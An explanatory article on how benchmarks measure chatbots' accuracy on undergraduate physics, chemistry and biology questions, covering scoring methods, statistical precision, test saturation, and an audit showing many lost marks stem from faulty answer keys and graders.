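# How accurately text-based chatbots answer undergraduate science questions, and where they fail

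## What the tests ask and how accuracy is counted

A text-based chatbot is a language model that answers typed questions in writing. Since 2020 researchers have measured how well chatbots handle physics, chemistry and biology by giving them exam questions and counting the correct answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Every model gets the same questions, so their scores can be compared. Undergraduate-level questions, like those in university textbooks and course exams, fall between school science and graduate study or research.

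The early tests were general. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including college-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, scored 43.9% overall and 26% in college chemistry, where blind guessing gives 25%. Problem sets from university textbooks followed in 2023, when *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) took 869 problems from ten textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available to the public, scored at most 43% on the problems without figures. By 2025 there were also tests for single subjects, such as *UGPhysics* (2025), which contains 5,520 undergraduate problems from 13 branches of physics. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues,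 2025) describes the same movement from broad science sets to specialised ones. Improving models drove much of the change. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) links the harder variants of the general tests to saturation, where the best models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them.

### What the model receives and returns

In the simplest tests, the model gets the text of the question, perhaps with instructions on how to set out the answer, and has no diagram, calculator or internet connection. The lack of diagrams matters because a text-only test has to drop problems with figures or describe the figures in words. Of the problems that Wang and colleagues took from an introductory physics textbook, 43% had a visual element.

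How models give their answers has changed since 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A to D GPT-3 rated most probable, so the model showed no working. Present-day chatbots answer in sentences, and reasoning models write out long working first. Asking an ordinary model for step-by-step working is an older technique with mixed results. On the textbook problems of Wang and colleagues, it lowered GPT-4's score from 33.8% to 28.5% but raised that of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, from 41.0% to 42.4%. Developers train reasoning models to do the working unprompted, and often provide a setting that controls how much they do. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at its "High" setting on five physics tests and at "Max" on a sixth. A score therefore applies to a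 model at a particular setting, which the model's name alone does not specify.

Giving a chatbot a calculating tool changes what the test measures, because the chatbot then has to write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. One of the textbook problems is to find the ratio of a black body's energy output at wavelengths of 450 and 700 nanometres, at 298 kelvin. Without a tool, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When it used the programming language Python for the arithmetic, it put a wavelength in the wrong place in the formula. Over the whole set, Wang and colleagues found that Python raised GPT-4's score from 30.4% to 43.2% but lowered GPT-4-Turbo's from 39.5% to 28.5%.

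Web search probably affects a test of textbook questions even more, since many of the solutions are online and a model may answer correctly only because it found the right page. Ansari and colleagues gave no tools to any model on the three tests whose questions come from public sources. On the three tests that experts wrote from scratch, two of their three models had tools, so scores from the two groups of tests do not measure quite the same ability.

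### From school science to research problems

MMLU's college-level examples are short. In the physics example, a Nichrome wire of length 2L and cross-section A is joined to another of length L and cross-section 2A. The free end of the longer wire is at 8.0 volts, the free end of the shorter wire is at 1.0 volt, and the task is to find the potential at the junction. The longer wire has four times the resistance of the shorter one, so four fifths of the 7-volt drop is across it, and the junction is at 2.4 volts.

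The chemistry example asks which of four statements about the lanthanide elements is false. The false statement is that atomic radii increase from lanthanum to lutetium, when in fact they decrease. In the biology example, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, and the question asks what share of the population carries the allele but is not expected to develop the cancer. Under Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, the rule that links allele frequencies to genotype frequencies, the allele's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20. Carriers therefore make up 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400, of the population. The biology question needs a short derivation and the chemistry question needs only memory, so "undergraduate level" covers rather different tasks.

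School and undergraduate science questions overlap. MMLU's high-school physics example, which is to calculate the work needed to move one electric charge near another (6.0 joules), could easily appear in a first-year university course. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) divides its 1,150 high-school items almost evenly into recall, conceptual and applied questions, and some applied school questions may well be harder than a college question that rests on one fact. *ChemPro* (2026), a set of 4,100 graded chemistry questions, sorts other chemistry tests into elementary, high-school, undergraduate and expert tiers, but labels of this sort mostly reflect where a question came from.

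The upper limit of undergraduate level is clearer, because people have taken the tests. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Reports on new models usually quote the hardest part, GPQA Diamond, which contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Research-level sets are harder still. One problem in CritPt, a physics set, is to find the number and energy of the lowest states of a quantum spin model on a small lattice. A high GPQA score is at best indirect evidence of accuracy on undergraduate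 questions, since a model may reason well about hard problems and still get routine ones wrong.

### Multiple choice, numbers and explanations

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes multiple choice as the most common format for tests of a model's knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it because free text is hard to evaluate, whereas a program can check a letter. However, a model can also earn marks by guessing. If it can solve a share s of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4. By this formula, GPT-3's score of 43.9% in 2020 corresponds to solving about 25% of the questions, and a score of 95% corresponds to solving about 93%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows that correcting for guessing lowers the scores of weak models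 much more than those of strong ones.

Numerical questions leave little room for guessing, but graders must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. Wang and colleagues accepted any number within 5% of the reference value. For the black-body problem above, whose answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, they would treat the power of ten as part of the unit and grade the 2.10, so anything from about 2.0 to 2.2 would pass. Many physics answers are formulas instead of numbers, and some are lists, so *UGPhysics* distinguishes seven answer types.

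A written explanation of, say, why the lanthanide radii shrink can be worded correctly in many ways, so whoever marks it needs a list of points to look for and a rule for partial credit. Most large tests avoid this by checking only the final answer. Ni and colleagues, discussing mathematics, object that sound reasoning with one small calculation error then earns nothing. A correct number also earns full marks even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. A high score on final answers is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations, and students mostly read the explanations.

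### Answer keys, graders and recorded errors

The answer key is the set of reference answers used for marking. It may come from the textbook or from the expert who wrote the question. The school-science benchmark kept only questions on which three language models agreed with the key. This removes some questions with faulty reference answers, but it also tends to remove questions that models get wrong.

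The grader decides whether a response matches the key, and it can be a person, a program that follows fixed rules, or another language model. An answer marked wrong may still be correct, and Ansari and colleagues sort the possible reasons for the mark as follows.

- A model error is a wrong answer to a well-posed question whose key is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3, when the question was how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, gave 23. The key says 46.
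- A grader error is a wrong mark for a correct answer, although the question and key are sound. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity, and a rule-based grader awarded zero.
- A benchmark error is a fault in the question or its key. The CritPt item on the spin model did not state which of two standard conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

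Sorting real cases into these categories takes subject knowledge. Even the chromosome question has an exception, since mature human red blood cells have no nucleus and hence no chromosomes. Sorting matters because Ansari and colleagues attributed most of the wrong marks they examined to the tests. But all three categories cover only answers that the grader rejected. Wrong answers marked correct, through a lucky guess or an equally wrong key, raise the score, and an audit of rejected answers alone cannot find them.

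### Accuracy over repeated attempts

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently if asked again, so testers often ask each question several times, and there is more than one way to add up the results. Suppose a model answers each of 10 questions four times. It is right all four times on 8 questions, twice on one, and never on the last.

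| Questions | Right in four tries | Correct answers | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 34 of 40 (85%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The 85% is mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts at each question. The 90% is pass@4, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts. The remaining figure is the share of questions answered correctly on every attempt, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026) call pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With more attempts, a model's expected pass@k rises or stays level, while its expected pass^k falls or stays level.

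Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If a tester has run n attempts at a question and c were correct, the chance that k of them chosen at random include at least one correct answer is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the question answered correctly in two of four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The chance that both chosen attempts are correct is 17%. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent, so in practice each one needs a new conversation.

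Mean@k is the relevant number for a student who asks once. Pass@4 applies to someone who asks four times and can recognise the correct answer among the four, which is much easier with computer code that one can run than with a homework problem.

Comparing mean@4 with pass@4 also shows what share of a model's lost points comes from questions it missed on every attempt. On 100 questions from *UGPhysics*, before any correction of the test, Ansari and colleagues recorded a mean@4 of 83% and a pass@4 of 85% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The model therefore missed 15 questions on all four attempts, which accounts for 15 of the 17 points it lost. Such consistent failures point to either a real gap in the model's ability or a fault in the test, and further attempts will not show which.

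### How precise a score is

A score also depends on which questions the test includes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies because of that sampling. If the accuracy is p and the number of questions is n, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 92% to 98%.

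Repeating each question reduces the standard error less than adding new questions does. Four attempts at each of 198 questions give 792 answers, and putting n = 792 into the formula would halve the standard error to 0.8 points. Miller explains that this is wrong because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the pool. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. Milletarì and Kundu also conclude that extra attempts do not reduce the uncertainty about unseen questions. If a model gets each question either always or never right, extra attempts do not reduce the standard error.

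Related questions cause a similar problem. *UGPhysics* presents its 5,520 problems in both English and Chinese, which makes about 11,000 items but far fewer independent ones. On another test that repeats its questions in several languages, Miller found that accounting for the repetition nearly doubled the standard error.

Small differences between models therefore deserve caution. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, a two-point gap is frequently within the noise even on a few thousand items. That overstates the noise for independent questions and scores near 95%, where p(1 − p) is small, but it holds for 198 questions. The difference between two such scores then has a standard error of about 2.2 points if they are treated as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces this standard error. The formula fails at a perfect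 score, where it gives a standard error of zero even though a model that answers all 198 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%.

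## Reported scores across the three sciences

The best chatbots score about 90% on MMLU-Pro and about 96% on GPQA Diamond, two widely used tests that include physics, chemistry and biology. Both are multiple-choice tests, as are the older MMLU and the much larger SuperGPQA. The four differ in how their questions were chosen, which affects what a score on each means.

### Where the questions come from

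MMLU's college-level sets in physics, chemistry and biology each have at least 100 test questions. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including undergraduate course material and practice questions for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Untrained people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. This estimate is rough because it combines the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates with educated guesses where those scores were missing.

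GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and a year later the leading models were still at 86% to 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attributed this plateau partly to faulty questions and built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, which eliminated half of the biology questions but only 27% of those in physics and chemistry. They then added problems from a science exercise website and two existing sets, including the textbook problems in *SciBench*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options, and human experts reviewed the result. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and 83% have ten options. Because the easiest questions are gone, a score on MMLU-Pro probably understates a model's accuracy on ordinary college questions.

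*SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions, 9,838 of them in science, with an average of 9.67 answer options. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate picked the sources, preferring worked examples from textbooks. Students at leading Chinese universities then rewrote the material as multiple-choice questions, and the makers used models' answers to weed out easy ones. Although the test's title refers to graduate disciplines, worked examples from textbooks may well be undergraduate material. The best model in early 2025, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8%, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

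GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is the smallest of the four. One of GPQA's creators, in a post hosted by NYU, says the whole collection cost about $120,000 to make. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists and three skilled non-specialists tried to answer each one.

Sources differ on the human baseline for GPQA Diamond. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, lists expert accuracy on the Diamond questions as 65%, but GPQA's creator says that figure is for the complete collection. The expert checkers' own accuracy on Diamond would be close to 100%, because questions were generally included only if both checkers answered them correctly. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) uses an expert baseline of 70%.

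### From 39% to 96% in three years

OpenAI's models show how fast GPQA scores rose. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, published most of the figures below on its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Date of model or result | GPQA score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
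| GPT-5 | 2025 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 95.2% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | second half of 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The largest increase, 23 points, is from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI reports 92% for GPT-5.2, which agrees with Vals AI's figure.

Models from other developers score about the same. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Vals AI's list with 95.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both have 93.4%. A less established leaderboard, also titled *GPQA Diamond*, lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5%.

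MMLU-Pro scores also rose, but not as high. GPT-4o led in 2024 with 72.6%. The highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page are now 89.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o scored about 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which is supposed to be harder, than on MMLU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on GPQA Diamond, with 91.7% according to Vals AI. This reversal suggests that difficulty is no longer what limits the scores. MMLU-Pro also covers subjects such as law, in which GPT-4o got only 51%, and faulty questions may lower its scores as well.

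### What a high GPQA score implies for easier questions

Some GPQA questions are not far above undergraduate level. In the sample question that Vals AI prints, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, this is 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. A student who has taken a first course in quantum mechanics could do this. One of the worked examples in Vals AI's prompt, a question about a recessive cancer allele, also appears in MMLU under college biology.

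A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond therefore probably knows most of the science in an undergraduate course, but it may answer fewer than 95% of the course's questions correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 95.2% on GPQA Diamond but only 83% on the undergraduate problems that Ansari and colleagues took from *UGPhysics*. Part of that gap is due to faults in the problem set, and part may be due to the answer format, since *UGPhysics* gives no options to choose from. Even so, a model's score on hard multiple-choice questions cannot be treated as a lower limit for its score on easier questions of another kind.

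Models can also fail questions that require very little knowledge. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got a school mathematics problem wrong, and that some models recommend walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned. The mathematics problem is something of a trick question that people also get wrong, and the newsletter's author finds that such cases are getting harder to find. They are a reason for caution about routine questions, but they do not show that such errors are common.

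### Saturation and the retirement of tests

The top models on the GPQA list differ by a few answers. Vals AI asks each model the 198 questions twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without, and its scores are consistent with an average over those 396 answers. If that is how they are calculated, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 378 right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 377.

A lead of this size is practically no evidence of which model is better. Suppose two models each answer the 198 GPQA Diamond questions once. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Even if the same model gets all of those right, there must be at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a six-to-nil split 3.1% of the time (2 × ½⁶) and a five-to-nil split 6.3% of the time. Six questions are worth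 3 points, and the first fifteen models on Vals AI's list are all within 3 points of the leader.

The rankings are therefore unstable. Vals AI puts Gemini 3.1 Pro one point ahead of the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the leaderboard that lists Gemini 4 Argon puts 3.1 Pro one point behind 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at its "Xhigh" setting and 96.1% at "Max".

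Errors in the questions also make high scores harder to interpret. GPQA's creator estimated that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, and guessed that the true share is near the upper end. Once a model's score passes that share, further gains come from predicting the question writers' mistakes rather than from knowing more science.

Evaluators have responded by dropping the tests. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, one revision of the Index kept seven tests, including GPQA Diamond but not MMLU-Pro. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, called GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPQA still made up 6% of the Index in June, but by September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed it as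 saturated. Vals AI gives the same reason for no longer running GPQA Diamond on new models.

The replacements are mostly harder or of a different kind. Artificial Analysis says the science part of its current Index consists of research workflows that a model carries out on a computer and a set of research-level physics problems. OpenAI introduced a test on which GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad questions and 25% on research tasks. Epoch AI's newsletter recommends giving up at least one feature of the old tests, such as text-only questions or easy grading. These changes make sense for ranking the best models, but they also mean that the main evaluators now publish less about how the newest models do on textbook material.

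### Developers' scores and independent ones

Many published scores come from the companies that built the models, and those companies benefit from high scores. Epoch AI checked whether developers overstate their results on GPQA Diamond by comparing the published scores of eight models, each from a different developer, with its own runs. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest difference in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta had reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67.0%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

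However, the comparison could not have detected a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so only an overstatement of roughly 4 to 6 points would have stood out. Developers reported seven of the eight published scores themselves, and a third party reported the other, for a Mistral model. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were above Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. The evidence therefore rules out gross inflation in these cases, but not an upward bias of about a point.

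Epoch AI's comparison ends with models from 2025. For three 2026 models, the list in *GPQA Diamond*, by There's AI For That, gives developers' scores that can be compared with Vals AI's independent ones. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a point lower than Vals AI's score, and OpenAI reported 93.6% for GPT-5.5, within half a point of Vals AI's. Anthropic reported 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 4 points higher than Vals AI's 90.2%, a difference of eight questions. The reason is unclear because the list gives no test conditions for Anthropic's score.

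Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that every stage of running a test involves choices that can change the result, so a gap like this need not mean that anyone exaggerated. Vals AI gives Claude Opus 4.1 two scores, 76.3% with long working switched on and 70.0% with it off, and Epoch AI's score of 73.2% is between them. A provider's filter may also block a question, although Artificial Analysis considers the effect on its scores immaterial.

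### Small and fast versions

Free chatbots often run on the smaller, cheaper models that developers sell alongside their largest ones. Vals AI tested several families of larger and smaller models on GPQA Diamond. Each row of the table lists models from most to least expensive.

| Family | Most expensive | Middle | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 85.6% | Mini: 80.3% | Nano: 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | Opus: 85.9% | Sonnet: 81.6% | Haiku: 72.2% |
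| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4: 91.7% | Mini: 83.1% | Nano: 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol: 95.2% | Terra: 90.9% | Luna: 91.7% |

Within OpenAI's model families, the gap between the most expensive and the cheapest model shrank from 22 points to under 4. GPT-5.6 Luna matches the full GPT-5.4 and costs about as much as GPT-5.4 Nano. But not every recent small model does as well, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 83.8%. A free chatbot may also run an older model than the newest one listed.

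How much a model reasons before answering can affect its score more than its size does. Vals AI recorded 85.4% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast with reasoning on and 62.1% with it off. The model took about 21 seconds per question with reasoning and under 4 without. The effect varies a good deal between models. The difference was only 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5 points higher with reasoning off.

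Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested eleven small or fast models on text questions and had them answer directly, with reasoning off or at the lowest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 88.7% on GPQA. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 64.8%, although Vals AI had measured 93.4% for it with far longer answers. The two groups may not have used exactly the same GPQA questions, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly 29 points. A model with an excellent published score may therefore be much less reliable when it replies quickly.

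The same experiment shows how much these models gain from eliminating options. Eltahir and colleagues combined the options from five GPQA questions on one topic into a single list of twenty and had the model match each question to its answer. The longer list should not lower the score of a model that knows the answers, but it gives a model that relies on ruling out weak options many more to rule out. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, fell about twice as far, from 65.5% to 50.8%. On MMLU-Pro, with questions in groups of three, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about one point and Google's small Gemma 4 26B lost 21.

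The pattern has exceptions. Gemma 3 12B, one of the weakest models, lost only about a point on GPQA. But students usually type a question without any options, so for them the gap between a small model and a large one may be wider than the gap between the multiple-choice scores in the table.

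## How wrong answer keys and faulty grading distort scores

When a chatbot is nearly always right, most of the marks it loses may be due to mistakes in the test. Suppose that 7 of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer and that a chatbot answers 98% of the other 93 correctly. It earns about 91 marks on those 93 and none on the remaining 7, where a correct answer doesn't match the key. Its recorded error rate is therefore about 9%, more than four times its real rate of 2%. A chatbot that can answer only half of the questions loses about half as many marks to the wrong keys, falling from 50% to 46.5%.

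A benchmark's answer key can realistically be wrong on about seven questions in a hundred. Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU to produce a revised version, MMLU-Redux, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the documented rate of wrong labels in MMLU as about 6.7%. The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics, so the rate in college physics, chemistry and biology may well be lower.

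### From the response to the mark

Some questions have no correct answer. In one multiple-choice question from PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, the model must choose an electron's time of flight without being given a distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time could not be determined. The answer key listed 33 nanoseconds, so the model got no credit.

In other cases, the question is sound but the answer key is wrong. One problem about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the key gave −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio cannot be negative. The question's writer had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2, and the grader marked it wrong.

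The grader can also fail when both the question and the key are correct. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top. The problem is to find the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball with a force P/√6, and the horizontal part of that force is P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force √3T. Setting these two horizontal forces equal gives T = P/(3√6), which is GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The key was √6P/18, which is the same expression with the top and bottom multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader gave the answer 0 because it scores answers by how far their written form is from that of the key.

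### The Yale audit

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published the most thorough check of such failures in September 2026. They tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six sets of physics questions, and asked physicists to work out why answers lost marks. *UGPhysics*, PHYBench (which runs from school to olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics use existing exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled from many contributors.

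Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from *UGPhysics*, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept only the 250 on which the original grader had rejected every attempt for review. The model had one attempt per question on *UGPhysics* and PRISM-Physics and up to five on the other two. Physics PhD students read the question, the reference solution and the model's response, and classified each case as a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and one reviewed the other 54. A third review settled any disagreement.

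Specialists checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of how the model had answered. Where possible, they repaired flawed questions instead of dropping them. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the specialists worked out their own.

The table gives the number of cases under each label and GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after the corrections. Scores are averages over four attempts (mean@4), except for the first CritPt figure, which Artificial Analysis published as an average over five attempts.

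| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Total | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UGPhysics* | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 56 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 98 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 32 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
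| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 26 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| All | 194 | 95 | 19 | 308 | | |

Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were the model's own errors. However, this total counts flawed questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt as benchmark errors even if the model was never marked wrong on them. The 250 rejected answers from the other four sets are a cleaner sample. Of these, 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 (about 5%) were model errors.

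Faulty grading can also create large differences between models that are about equally good. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, 20 points above GPT-5.6-Sol's 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions and changed the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2%.

### The undergraduate problems in *UGPhysics*

*UGPhysics* is the set closest to ordinary coursework, but its textbook-style problems don't guarantee a correct answer key. Ansari and colleagues drew 100 of its 5,520 English problems at random, and reviewers judged at least 18 of them faulty. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%.

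One of the 18 questions is about a mass on a spring with friction. Critical damping is the amount of friction at which a displaced mass settles fastest without overshooting its resting position. The question is whether a mass with less friction can ever return to that position faster. The answer key was "no", but a lightly damped mass released from rest passes through the resting position after a finite time, while a critically damped one only approaches it. GPT-5.6-Sol answered "yes" and was marked wrong. The reviewer suspected that the question's writer had meant to include "without overshoot".

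After dropping the 18 questions, Ansari and colleagues ran all three models again on the remaining 82. GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 rose from 83.0% to 92.1%, Claude Fable 5's from 78.3% to 87.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86.5% to 90.9%.

The appendix to the audit explains how GPT-5.6-Sol could still lose 8 points when reviewers had found only one model error. The 22 reviewed cases came from a run with one attempt per question. In that run, the grader accepted the other 78 answers, and no expert checked them. The 82 retained questions are those 78 plus four of the reviewed ones. The corrected score came from a new run, with four attempts at each question and a different grader.

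GPT-5.6-Sol gave 302 correct answers out of 328 (92.1%). Its pass@4 was 93.9%, so it missed five questions on all four attempts, accounting for 20 of the 26 rejected answers. Only four of the retained questions had been reviewed, and the model's answer had been correct on three of those, so most of the five are probably questions that the first grader had accepted. The model may have got them wrong all along, their keys may be wrong, or the new grader may be rejecting correct answers. Ansari and colleagues examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing, but the examples they describe come from other sets. If all five were faults of the test, the model's accuracy on the other 77 questions would be 98% (302 of 308), and if none were, it would stay at 92%.

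### Errors that the audit could not find

Both of those percentages assume that the accepted answers were correct, but reviewers saw only rejected answers on four of the six sets. Indirect evidence suggests that models do earn some marks on flawed questions. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 83.0% on *UGPhysics*, so the grader accepted 332 of its 400 answers. Only 328 of the questions survived the review, so at least 4 of the accepted answers were to questions that reviewers later judged faulty. If the model was right on 92% of the sound questions in that run too, the number was about 30. The minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 18. Nobody checked whether these answers were wrong, and some may have been right, since a badly worded question can still have a usable key.

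The audit may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because reviewers examined only questions that this model had failed. If GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched a wrong key, the question stayed in the test and still counts against any model that answered correctly. This could partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol on *UGPhysics* before the audit and behind it afterwards, although the final gap of 1.2 points is too small to mean much.

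The labels are less certain than they appear from the totals. When two students reviewed the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect the number of model errors. But in 22 cases only one of the two students blamed the model, and the final count included only 12 model errors. The rules also lowered that count, because they classified a flawed question as a benchmark error even if the model's answer was also bad. The students also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which could have influenced their judgement. The true share of model errors among the rejected answers may therefore be somewhat higher than 5%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the main conclusion.

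A more basic objection is that dropping questions a model failed will always raise its score. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly but was marked wrong because the key was wrong. The results on CMT-Benchmark support them, since GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points there with the same grader after the specialists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one.

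Most of the gain on CritPt came before any questions were repaired. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 questions in their original wording when graded against the specialists' solutions, compared with 32.3% in Artificial Analysis's run on all 70. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 CritPt questions and reported 88.4% for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The two audits used different corrections and graders, so their agreement is reassuring, even though Anthropic has an interest in a high score.

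### Answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

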